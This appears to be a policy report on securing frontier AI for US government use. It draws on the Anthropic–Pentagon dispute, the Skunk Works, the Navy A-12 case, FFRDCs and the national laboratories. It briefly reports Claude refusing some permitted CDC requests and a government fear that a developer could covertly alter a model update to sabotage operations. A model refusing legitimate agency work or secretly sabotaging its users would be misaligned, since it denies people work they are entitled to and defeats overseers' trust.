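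If so, OpenAI obtained limits much like those the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. The wording may explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently, but outsiders cannot compare the terms because the government redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

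The Intercept also received two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to reduce how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. The documents on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so the omission is weak evidence of what those developers accepted.

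### How far a supplier can set conditions

The Pentagon's supporters stress how much the military depends on the product. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations less certain. For example, Michael recalled in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two restrictions. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably see the call as a request for permission.

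The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model is weaker. Michael first warned that the company could shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed copies, the government's lawyers argued that the company might deliver a secretly altered update. Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain why the Pentagon's testing would miss such a change.

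An altered update is still harder to rule out than a remote shutdown, because a developer shapes a model's behavior during training and testers cannot try every prompt. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix it, but a supplier's choices had interfered with an agency's work even though the supplier had no access to the agency's systems. Every developer has this power, however. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden, so its only reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it distrusted the company.

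The two courts therefore disagreed on whether refusing a contract term, and publicly defending that refusal, can count as evidence that a company is a security risk. CCIA, a trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, criticizes the appeals court in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the legal meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaving contractors unsure what might qualify. Anthropic argues in its petition, as described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

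The government can threaten a developer with a punishment far larger than its contract, especially if the developer has a large commercial business. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that full enforcement would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

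Justice Department lawyers later told the California court that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing software for military systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, Hegseth's broader announcement had frightened customers.

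Even when the government accepts a condition, compliance is hard to check. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran in 2026, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A developer that cannot see prompts has to rely on the customer's word, its own engineers at military sites, or whatever audits the contract allows.

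A supplier of finished models can therefore refuse a use before it signs, but it has little control after delivery, and if it refuses, it may lose more than the contract. Its bargaining position depends on how easily the customer can switch. The Pentagon needed about six months to replace most of its classified use of Claude, and Michael has since called the department's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Anthropic had a stronger position with Mythos because agencies wanted the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

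A developer entering such an agreement should ensure that the contract lists the prohibited uses, names an official who can decide on exceptions quickly, and sets out an orderly handover if the agreement ends. These terms would have dealt with several of the practical complaints in the Anthropic case, but they cannot stop the government from using its powers under other laws.

### What stays outside the classified network

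The government can use finished models with its secret data, but the developer's copies of the weights stay as exposed as before. Claude Gov differs from the commercial version, but a thief who stole the weights of a comparable commercial model would probably gain most of the same abilities.

Training methods and new findings also stay outside the classified networks. For example, a supply agreement would not have covered the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI found them with unreleased models. The researchers who know how to build the next model can still travel, discuss their work and join a competitor, within their employer's limits.

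Planners who want the government to be able to use the best available models can stop at this step and focus on faster approvals and better tools on classified networks. Keeping a foreign state from stealing the weights requires extending classified protection to the places where the developer trains and stores them.

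## Option one: a secret division inside a private company

A developer that wants classified protection for its own research can set up a secret division with its own staff, rooms and budget. The division works for a government customer while the rest of the company carries on its commercial business. Lockheed has run such a division, the Skunk Works, since 1943. Its engineers were Lockheed employees, its profits went to Lockheed's shareholders, and a Lockheed manager decided how to design and build each aircraft.

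### How the Skunk Works ran its programs

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, a Lockheed engineer, founded the division to build an early jet fighter, and later wrote fourteen rules based on its first projects. Nicolai (1997), in *Skunk Works Lessons Learned*, reprints them with comments from his own work there. Seven of them matter most for a secret AI division:

- The manager has nearly complete control of the program and reports to a division president or someone higher.
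- The company and the customer each run a small project office, and the customer's manager has as much authority as the company's.
- The manager restricts the number of people on the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual number.
- Staff write as few reports as possible but record important work thoroughly.
- The customer pays on time, so that the company does not have to keep borrowing.
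- The manager strictly controls outsiders' access to the project and its staff. Nicolai recommends this even when the customer does not ask for secrecy, because it saves money.
- The company rewards good work with pay that does not depend on how many people an employee supervises.

Another rule requires a monthly cost review that includes a forecast of the final bill. Nicolai adds that none of this works unless the customer agrees to follow the rules too.

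The U-2 spy plane shows the rules in practice. According to an official CIA history (1992), the agency's project head, Richard Bissell, had his own contracting, finance and security staff and did not need help from other departments. He told Lockheed what the plane had to do, without the detailed technical specifications the Air Force usually included. Johnson began taking engineers off other Lockheed projects in November 1954, before there was a contract, and could not tell their supervisors why. He put the designers within 50 feet of the assembly line, so they could usually fix a fault in hours. The money came from a CIA reserve that the agency's director could spend without the usual paperwork. In February 1955, Bissell kept the work going by mailing a check to Johnson's home.

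The Pentagon's modern version of this arrangement is the special access program, a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level alone would require. Each participant needs a clearance, approval by name and a security briefing, a process known as being "read in." Under Executive Order 13526, only the president and a few senior officials, such as the defense and energy secretaries, can create one of these programs, so a developer would need a government sponsor. Whoever creates the program must find that the threat to the information is exceptional.

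These limits keep out spies but can also keep out auditors, cost analysts and most of the company's own executives. Johnson was cleared to tell only two Lockheed executives about the U-2, according to Core Memory's *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things*. Narrow access can also make contractors less efficient. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in December 2020 the Pentagon gave a group of companies broader access to classified programs, hoping they would control costs better.

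### Results on four aircraft

The division's best-known projects varied widely in size and outcome:

| Aircraft | Customer | Staff | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80, a jet fighter | Army Air Forces | 23 engineers and about 100 shop workers | Delivered in 143 days |
| U-2, a spy plane | CIA | 25 engineers at first, 81 staff later | First flight about eight months after approval; 20 aircraft for $19.0 million, under a $22.5 million contract |
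| A-12, a faster spy plane, code-named Oxcart | CIA | More than 1,800 people at the test site alone | First flight in spring 1962, about a year after the promised delivery; cost far above the $96.6 million quoted for 12 aircraft |
| F-117, a stealth attack plane | Air Force | 340 for the demonstrator, 2,500 for development, 4,000 for production | First flight 31 months after the decision to develop it |

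Lockheed delivered the XP-80 early by all accounts, but sources differ on the deadline. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy* puts delivery seven days ahead of the requirement, while Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024), which draws on Johnson's memoir, says he had promised the plane in 180 days. The formal contract arrived four months after work began.

The final U-2 bill, which the National Security Archive obtained from the CIA, included $1.9 million in profit, about a tenth of the total. The low price is a little misleading because it excluded the engines, which the government supplied, and the cameras, which the CIA budgeted for separately.

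Oxcart is a better test of the method, because the same company and customer used it on a much harder aircraft. *Archangel*, a CIA history (Robarge, 2012), reports that the agency's representatives at first preferred a rival design from Convair because it was harder to see on radar. Lockheed won largely because it had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget. Johnson insisted on running the new project the same way, and Bissell agreed.

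The plane had to fly at more than three times the speed of sound, which would heat its skin to over 550 degrees Fahrenheit. Lockheed therefore built it from titanium, but had to reject about 80 percent of the early deliveries. The engines were also late. McIninch's *The Oxcart Story* recounts that when Johnson reported another delay in 1961, Bissell replied that he trusted it would be the last "short of a severe earthquake in Burbank". The CIA then placed a senior aeronautical engineer at Lockheed to monitor the work. In late 1963 the agency's director told President Lyndon Johnson that the program had spent $400 million and needed $300 million more to finish 15 aircraft for the CIA and the Air Force.

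The method did not prevent delays and overruns on a difficult new technology. But Lockheed told the CIA about them as they happened, and the contract let the two sides reassess the cost, which they did several times. The CIA also wanted the plane enough to keep paying.

The F-117 shows that a secret division can grow large. At the program's peak, thousands of people worked on the plane, though Lockheed's management team had only 20 to 30 people and the Air Force's office was about the same size. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the plane's existence until 1988. The contract guaranteed only the plane's radar visibility, weapon accuracy and mission range. All other specifications were goals that the engineers could compromise on.

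### Did the method cause the success?

Lockheed credits Johnson's approach for the division's success, and some evidence supports this. Johnson had retired before the division built the F-117, and he had dismissed the radar calculations behind it as "theoretical claptrap", so the success did not depend on his judgment alone. In October 1970 an Air Force colonel named Hartley wrote to the director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, that more than 30 other major contractors had worked this way on secret projects. He wrote that government offices of two to 20 people had managed complex projects, while an ordinary Air Force program office might have 200 to 300. The approach had cut the number of engineering drawings for a rocket stage called the Agena D from 3,900 to 350.

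Ten days later, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Additional Thoughts on the "Skunk Works" Concept* (1970) instead attributed the successes mainly to the projects themselves, which were "uncommon, unique and largely classified", and mostly short-lived, with a definite end. Talented people worked hard on them because they were special, and the usual reviews and committees did not get in the way. The memo warned that the work would stop being special if the Pentagon ran everything like this. Another officer called Hartley's paper "very biased" and said the central issue was how to limit the number of projects run this way.

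The evidence cannot fully separate these explanations. Hartley listed successes and no failures, and Johnson's admirers mostly do the same. Nicolai's 1997 paper presents DarkStar, an unmanned spy plane with a one-page specification, as a model of cost control. By then a DarkStar prototype had crashed on its second flight, and the Pentagon cancelled the program in 1999. Johnson complained that companies wanted the benefits of a Skunk Works but would not give one person enough authority. He may have been right, but his complaint makes the method hard to disprove, because supporters can always blame a failure on the company for not following the rules.

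The record supports using the method for an urgent, unusual project with a clear end and a customer who will accept risk. It contains much less evidence about using the method for a permanent research program.

### The Navy's A-12 and the cost of keeping reviewers out

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop a stealthy attack plane for its aircraft carriers. The plane was also called the A-12 but had no connection with Oxcart. The project was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The development contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above the ceiling.

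The first warnings came in March and July 1989, when a Navy cost analyst estimated that the contract could exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million, but the program manager gave his superiors a lower figure. That autumn, the Pentagon comptroller's staff wrote a paper predicting a $500 million overrun, but the department withdrew it after senior officials disagreed.

Gary Christle ran the Pentagon office that normally checked the costs of large contracts. Abba (2026), who worked for him, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the A-12 program's secrecy had kept the office from doing its routine review. Christle first saw the program's cost reports on March 26, 1990, and within a day or two he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion and finish at least a year late.

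John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, did not press the warning. He considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on this program. Christle was new because access limits had kept him out, so secrecy both delayed the warning and made it easier to dismiss. On April 26, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was sound. Five weeks later, the contractors admitted that they could not absorb the overrun or meet the schedule.

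Cheney refused to rescue the program, and the Navy cancelled the contract on January 7, 1991. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion and demanded $1.35 billion back, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991), a summary of testimony by Congress's audit agency. The two sides settled their lawsuit only in 2014, according to the National Security Journal.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. An inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, found that the existing controls would have revealed the trouble if officials had used them properly. Abba writes that the contractors' cost-tracking systems were excellent, but managers ignored the results, and one admiral suppressed bad news to protect an upcoming approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, along with protective Navy officials,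 timid Pentagon staff and overoptimistic contractors. It reports that officials dropped standard reporting procedures and passed information by word of mouth. Johnson's rules, by contrast, required few reports but a thorough record.

The access rules also gave the contractor some control over its own inspectors. In January 1990, government cost analysts visiting General Dynamics had to hand over their notes for a security review before they left. One set then disappeared, and the company concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General questioned any procedure that lets a contractor control its overseers' work, and recommended that the defense secretary look at oversight of special access programs in general.

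According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), Congress had already required the president to report every year on each special access program, and the Pentagon to submit regular cost reports on the aircraft that became the A-12. Such reports do little good if their figures come from a program office that plays down bad news.

Both A-12 programs ran late and over budget in secret. The CIA had its own engineer at the factory and could reprice its contract. The Navy's contractors, however, faced a fixed price ceiling and had a financial reason to stay optimistic. Nicolai argues that companies should never develop new aircraft at a fixed price. The U-2 contract had a fixed price but provided for a cost review three-quarters of the way through.

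In an AI division, the hidden problem could be a dangerous flaw in a model instead of a cost overrun. The company's own safety researchers or outside testers might be the most likely to catch it, but a strict access list could exclude both. The Navy's case also raises a problem for a joint project between developers. A Pentagon analyst thought McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had withheld useful technology from each other because they were on opposing teams for an Air Force fighter contract.

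### Where a frontier developer differs

Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers would make a team about the size of the F-117 demonstrator's, so the number of people is not the main obstacle.

Separating those people from the rest of the company is much harder. Johnson gave the Skunk Works its own machine shop and purchasing department so it could operate independently of Lockheed's main plant. An AI division training its own leading model would need a separate computing cluster and copies of much of the company's software. It would be cheaper for the division to secretly adapt a model that the commercial side had already trained. That would protect the adapted model and whatever the division discovers with it, but not the original weights, which a supply agreement also leaves unprotected.

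Funding is another difference. The CIA paid for the U-2 and was its main customer, and the 20 aircraft cost a little over $200 million in today's prices. AI developers spend billions of dollars on computing, and much of that comes from investors who expect the models to be sold to the public. If the government makes a model too secret to sell, it will have to replace the investors' money. The company would also lose what it learns from millions of users, who find faults and new uses that a small staff would miss.

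An aircraft project also has a natural end. Lockheed agreed on what the U-2 would do, wrote a 35-page specification and delivered 20 planes. An AI developer cannot say precisely what a model will be able to do before training it, and the developer releases a new model every few months. Some AI work, such as checking a list of ciphers for weaknesses or adapting a model to one agency's data, can still have a clear end.

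The last difference is that a large AI site is harder to hide. The CIA tested Oxcart at a remote base in Nevada, with a cover story about radar research. State law required companies to report the names of contract staff who stayed more than 48 hours, so the CIA appointed them all as government consultants, who were exempt. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city, need new power lines and show up clearly in commercial satellite images. A developer cannot hide one, though it can guard what happens inside, as Los Alamos does. A foreign government would still know where to direct its spies and could estimate how much computing power the site has.

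### Which rules to keep

Most of Johnson's rules suit a small AI division, but several break down if the division tries to train a leading model:

| Rule | How far it carries over |
|---|---|
| Near-complete authority for the manager | Fully for research and hiring, but someone else should decide whether a dangerous model is safe to use |
| Small offices on both sides | Fully, if the government can find a few officials who understand the models |
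| Severe limits on headcount | Well for one subject; a full training run also needs many data-center and software staff |
| Few reports | Well for routine paperwork, but the division needs complete records of its training runs and tests |
| Timely funding | Well for a small contract, badly for a project that needs billions of dollars from Congress every year |
| Tight access control | Well for new findings, badly for abilities that the company also sells in its public models |
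| Pay by performance | Fully within the company, though contract rules may limit how much of the pay the government repays |

A secret division makes the most sense for a narrow project, such as the small cryptography team that the NSA wanted in 2026. A few dozen people would work under classified rules, and everyone else would keep their jobs, managers and pay. The company could keep its shareholders if it passed the government's checks on foreign ownership.

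The sponsor should admit at least one cost analyst and one technical reviewer from outside the program on the first day, and let them store their notes with the government. At least one of the developer's directors and one of its senior safety researchers should also have access to the program, because a board cannot supervise work it knows nothing about. The contract should have an end date and a point at which both sides can revise the price. If the division later needs to train its own leading model, the developer and the government should negotiate a new arrangement, because the project will no longer meet the conditions that made the Skunk Works successful.

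## Option two: a federally funded research center

The government uses federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for research it expects to need for decades, whereas Lockheed's secret division worked best on urgent projects with a clear end. FFRDC staff work for a university, a nonprofit corporation or a company, and at some centers they handle classified material every day. A center gets steady funding and unusual access to government data, but gives up most of its freedom to sell what it makes.

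### The rules for a center

The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing. The government is now rewriting the regulation, and a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows the FFRDC rules moving from section 35.017 to sections 35.401 through 35.409. Another law firm, Wiley, reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have already adopted the new text as an interim measure. Officials formally proposed the change on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. They gave no date for a final version, so anyone drafting an agreement should check the wording again.

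The interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the test of unmet need, the five-year limit on each agreement, the special access to data and the ban on competing. The more detailed rules are:

- The agency and the center sign a sponsoring agreement, which states the center's purpose, who owns the equipment if the relationship ends, and whether the center may work for anyone else.
- Before each renewal, the agency reviews whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center is still objective and cost-effective. The head of the agency approves the result.
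- The special access covers government employees and buildings as well as data.
- The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest and must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.
- The ban on competing for federal contracts does not cover contracts to run an FFRDC.
- The center may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorizes it.

The ban on competing makes the special access acceptable to industry, because a company has less to fear from showing an unreleased product to a center that cannot use the knowledge to win the company's customers.

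A company may run a center if it keeps the center as an autonomous organization or a separate operating unit. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counts four centers as industry-run: Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and a cancer laboratory. They spent $11.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, more than a third of the total for all centers. But the Pentagon's ten centers are all nonprofit, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*.

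### The size of the sector and its disputes

The country's 41 centers had 96,266 research and development staff in fiscal 2025, including 45,978 researchers, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel*. Twelve large centers accounted for $25.5 billion of the sector's $31.8 billion in spending. Businesses supplied only $256.7 million, less than 1 percent, according to the same agency, so the centers have little experience relying on private customers for funding.

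Congress has argued about these centers for decades. Gallo describes five disputes, and each would affect an AI center.

Government oversight of research centers has been criticized as both too weak and too intrusive. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2022 that the Pentagon office responsible for the department's centers lacked yearly information on how well those centers performed. Critics of the Energy Department say its officials approve and double-check decisions that research managers should make.

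Companies also object that centers take work that private firms could do. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders, wrote that for-profit firms could provide most of the technical services that once only a center could offer. The board still saw good reasons to use centers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. The objection is stronger in frontier AI, where private developers lead.

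Congress limits the Pentagon's centers to prevent "mission creep", the spread of centers into work outside their original purpose. Every year since 1993, it has prohibited the Pentagon from establishing new ones. It also caps the staff time the Pentagon can buy from existing centers, currently at 6,053 staff-years, and requests far exceed the cap. A new AI center under the Pentagon would therefore need Congress to lift the ban, and an AI program inside an existing center would have to take staff time from other work.

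The fourth dispute is about contracts awarded without competition. RAND, for example, has run the Air Force's research center since 1946. The Energy Department now holds competitions more often, but in 2009 it reported that a competition took about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also reported that most new operators had performed no better than the old ones. Keeping the same operator for a long time may protect a mediocre one, but it also reassures researchers who are thinking of leaving a secure job to join the center.

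The last dispute is about the Energy Department's laboratory buildings, which are 46 years old on average and close to the end of their planned life. But an AI center would probably need a new data center whichever agency sponsored it.

### University-affiliated centers

The Pentagon also sponsors 15 university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), which have similar long-term ties to their sponsor. A UARC must belong to a university and include education in its mission, but it has more freedom than a federally funded research center to compete for public and private contracts. Gallo reports that federal agencies committed $355,000 to one UARC in fiscal 2023 and $963 million to another.

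The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering can approve a new UARC after a competitive selection, and the department added one at Howard University in 2023. The yearly ban covers only new FFRDCs, so a UARC may be the Pentagon's easiest way to create an AI center. The University of Maryland has had a UARC for intelligence and security since 2017. But a university has no shares to give its researchers, and it would have to keep classified work away from foreign students and open seminars.

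### The mathematicians who work for the NSA

The closest existing model for a classified AI center is the Center for Communications and Computing, which the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs for the NSA. Its history goes back to 1959, and it has sites in Princeton, New Jersey; La Jolla, California; and Bowie, Maryland. Researchers there work on making and breaking codes, on network operations and on high-performance computing, according to IDA's *About CCC*. The La Jolla site also lists machine learning.

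IDA employs the researchers, and the NSA, as sponsor, approves the work. Christopher Green, who oversees all three IDA sites, and Tad White, who directs the Bowie site, both came from the NSA. White started there as a mathematician in 1994 and later led the agency's Mathematics Research Group. Managers with this background know what the sponsor needs and have its trust, but they may find it harder to tell former colleagues that a favored project is a mistake.

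The center spent $89.0 million in fiscal 2025, 36 percent more than in fiscal 2021, and all of it came from the Defense Department, the NSA's parent. The Princeton site employs more than 40 mathematicians and computer scientists with doctorates, according to *Research Staff Member*, a 2024–25 job advertisement from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The total for all three sites is harder to establish, but the Pentagon's policy-study centers spend about $450,000 of defense money for each staff-year that Congress allows them. At that rate, $89.0 million would pay for about 200 researchers, or fewer if much of the money goes to computers.

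The sites recruit much as a mathematics department does. *CCR-L Research Staff Member*, a June 2026 advertisement from the IDA Center for Communications Research in La Jolla, asks for a cover letter and three references who can discuss the applicant's research. It describes the work as collaborative, with no teaching and few administrative duties. Applicants must be American citizens, and IDA will sponsor a clearance but prefers people who already have one. Even so, IDA expected new staff to start in the first half of 2027, at least six months after the advertisement.

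The sites also bring in academics for SCAMP, a ten-week summer program where they work on a few hard problems with IDA staff and NSA employees. CCR Princeton has run SCAMP since the 1950s. The program lets IDA assess possible recruits over several weeks and lets university mathematicians contribute without changing jobs.

Some of the center's mathematics is public. In the 1960s, Leonard Baum and his colleagues at Princeton published work that led to the Baum–Welch algorithm, a method for fitting statistical models that later became important in speech recognition. They could publish the general mathematics while the NSA kept its own uses secret. An AI center would find it harder to separate the two, because a new training method may itself be what it wants to keep from a rival.

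IDA shows that good researchers will do secret work for a nonprofit for decades. But outsiders cannot judge the results, and the work needs far fewer people and computers than training a frontier model does. The arrangement would suit the small cryptography team that the NSA wanted in 2026, if the team could use a developer's models on a classified network.

### The proposed National AI Laboratory

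The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. The laboratory would advance the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, develop the methods behind international standards, find security risks in American and foreign models, and advise on exports and export controls. Most of this work would be unclassified, though some staff might need clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak secret data.

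The proposed prototype would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Either would take time to create. The Commerce Department's existing cybersecurity center took 17 months from the first public notice to the final contract, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models.

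The main argument for an FFRDC is that it could hire AI researchers more easily, because its staff are exempt from the pay cap that applies to most federal employees. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice that cap, and pay senior researchers at least five times the cap.

IDA's salaries suggest that this freedom would close only part of the gap. The usual federal pay cap was about $195,000 in 2025, so the proposal's figures work out to about $390,000 for a new doctorate and nearly $1 million for a senior researcher. In its La Jolla advertisement, IDA gives a range of $111,515 to $283,015 and warns that few people start near the top. A new center could set a higher scale, but the government would have to agree to reimburse those salaries.

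The proposal also argues that researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to study important problems and publish the results, and notes that some have left companies for universities that pay much less. This is plausible for an open laboratory, but researchers at a classified center could publish much less of their work. The center would have to attract them with its mission, stable funding and problems they could not work on elsewhere.

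### Could a center train frontier models?

A center could evaluate frontier models with little change to existing practice. It would need copies of the models, testers with security clearances, and computing that the Federation estimates would cost millions of dollars a year. Developers could share unreleased models with some confidence, because the center could not bid against them for government work. The same staff could advise agencies on what to buy or restrict.

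The acquisition rules do not forbid a center from training models, but the sponsor would first have to show that existing contractors could not meet the need as effectively. Developers already train the best models, so the sponsor would need a narrower reason than wanting a good one. It might need a model trained entirely on secret data, or the training might be so sensitive that no company's security is adequate. The developers could answer that they could provide adequate security if the government paid for it.

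Money would be a larger obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of creating an industry-scale model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A large center could afford that once, since Sandia spent $4.7 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025. Keeping up with the leading developers would cost far more, because they also pay for experiments, failed runs, new chips and the next model. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than nine times what all 41 centers spent on research and development in fiscal 2025. A training center would need billions of dollars from Congress every year and would have no sales to cover a shortfall.

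The center would also have to persuade an experienced team to join. Few people know how to run the largest training projects, and a center that hired them one at a time might take years to catch up.

A center could realistically adapt a developer's finished model to secret data or train smaller models to test ideas. Either would give the government more independence than only buying models, and a team of IDA's size might be enough. To train a leading model, a center would need a budget like Sandia's, and most of a developer's research team would probably have to move there.

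### Why shares and product sales do not fit

A nonprofit corporation can pay salaries and reasonable bonuses, but it has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to private owners. IDA offers its La Jolla researchers a retirement contribution worth 10 percent of salary, but it cannot offer them stock. A researcher who moved there from an AI developer would give up any further stock awards, which may be worth more than the salary.

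A developer could try to avoid this by running a center as a subsidiary and giving the staff shares in the parent company. The acquisition rules allow a company to operate a center, though the Pentagon's practice of using nonprofits would probably rule out a defense sponsor. The center would add little to the value of the shares, because it would earn at most a fee from the government. Even a center classed as industry-run in the statistics may have an operator with no outside shareholders. The operator of Los Alamos, for example, is a partnership of a nonprofit and two university systems.

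The conflict-of-interest rule is also a problem. If the center tested other companies' models, its parent could profit from what the testers learned, and its staff would own shares that rose when a rival did badly. A developer's subsidiary could credibly train or adapt models for the government, but a separate organization should evaluate other companies' models.

A center's sponsoring agreement would bar it from competing for federal contracts, which limits its ability to sell products. Suppose a center trained a model for the NSA and found that the model was also very good at writing software. The center could not bid to supply the model to the Treasury. It could work for the Treasury without a competition only if no private company offered the same thing, and several companies already offer models that write software well.

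The clause in the sponsoring agreement covers only federal contracts, not sales to private customers, but a broader rule prohibits a center from using its special access to compete with the private sector at all. A model built with government data and computers would almost certainly depend on that access. The center could license the technology to a company, since the Pentagon expects its research laboratories to pass new technology to industry, but the company would then own the product and earn most of the profit.

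Because the ban applies only to the center, a developer could keep selling its own models while a subsidiary trained secret ones. The developer would have to keep the center's data and discoveries out of its products. If the secret model had to be trained from scratch, the government would pay to repeat much of the work that the developer's investors had already funded.

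## Option three: a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor

The largest FFRDCs are national laboratories on government land, with guarded fences, supercomputers and thousands of staff who already hold nuclear clearances. The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and outside organizations run 16 of them under management and operating (M&O) contracts. In fiscal 2025 the department supplied $18.2 billion, or 58 percent, of the federal money FFRDCs spent on research and development, according to NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* (2026).

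### How the contract works

An M&O contract divides the work between the department and the operator in roughly this way:

1. The department owns the land, buildings and equipment, including what the operator buys with contract money.
2. It chooses an operator, usually through a competition. Triad's contract for Los Alamos began in 2018 with a five-year term and options for five more years.
3. The operator appoints the director, hires the staff and runs the research. The department sets the laboratory's mission and approves its yearly program and budget.
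4. The operator pays wages and suppliers from an account that the department fills, so it puts up little money of its own. The department can refuse to cover a cost that its rules do not allow.
5. Each year the department grades the operator on matters such as research, security and construction. The grade determines how much of the available fee the operator earns.
6. When the contract ends, the department can hold a new competition. The winner takes over the site and normally has to offer jobs to everyone below the senior managers.

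The fee is usually a few percent of the budget at most, but the department can cut it sharply. In fiscal 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The department paid the laboratory's operator about $6 million of a possible $63 million, and the contract later went to Triad.

A developer that became a laboratory's operator would risk losing staff to a rival, because the staff stay when the operator changes. If it moved its best people there and then lost the next competition for the contract, the rival would take over the site, the computers and most of the team.

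The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The Army first planned to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers, but several physicists Robert Oppenheimer was recruiting, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected that military rank would interfere with research. The University of California became the employer instead, under a 1943 contract that its business officer negotiated without knowing what the laboratory was for. The university provided payroll, purchasing and a civilian name, while the Army controlled the site. A private employer helped the government recruit people who would not have joined it directly. That is also the main reason to consider the model for AI. Federal control over operators has grown much stronger since then.

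### Los Alamos in 2026

Los Alamos National Laboratory had a budget of $5.28 billion in fiscal 2025, according to its *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). The Albuquerque Journal reported a staff of 16,487, not counting contractors. The site covers almost 40 square miles and has about 900 facilities, 13 of them nuclear. The laboratory estimates that replacing it all would cost $39.1 billion.

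The laboratory is growing, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Its appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $5.5 billion, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Deputy Director Of Operations Mark Davis Briefs County Council*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* puts the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at about $7 billion, with 86 percent for weapons. An AI project there would compete with weapons production for buildings, electricity and the director's attention.

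Businesses paid for only $45.6 million, or about 1 percent, of Sandia's $4.08 billion in research and development in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). The Defense Department paid for much more, $1.29 billion, so the Pentagon or the NSA could pay for AI work at an Energy Department site without creating a center of its own.

### What a laboratory could offer AI researchers

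A weapons laboratory already has armed guards, classified networks, counterintelligence officers and managers who have spent their careers under security rules. A developer would take years to build the same protections. These protections do not replace careful vetting of staff, since Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working at wartime Los Alamos.

The laboratories also take on many new staff. Los Alamos's deputy director of operations told the county council that the laboratory expected to hire between 1,000 and 1,200 people in 2026. A developer's team of a few hundred would be a large addition, but the laboratory already has a way to absorb new staff. However, the existing staff are mostly experts in other fields, and few have trained a frontier model.

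The weapons laboratories hold data that exist nowhere else, including results from more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out before it stopped testing in 1992. These data could make a model much better at weapons physics but would do little for its general abilities. A model trained on the data would probably count as Restricted Data, which would rule out a public version.

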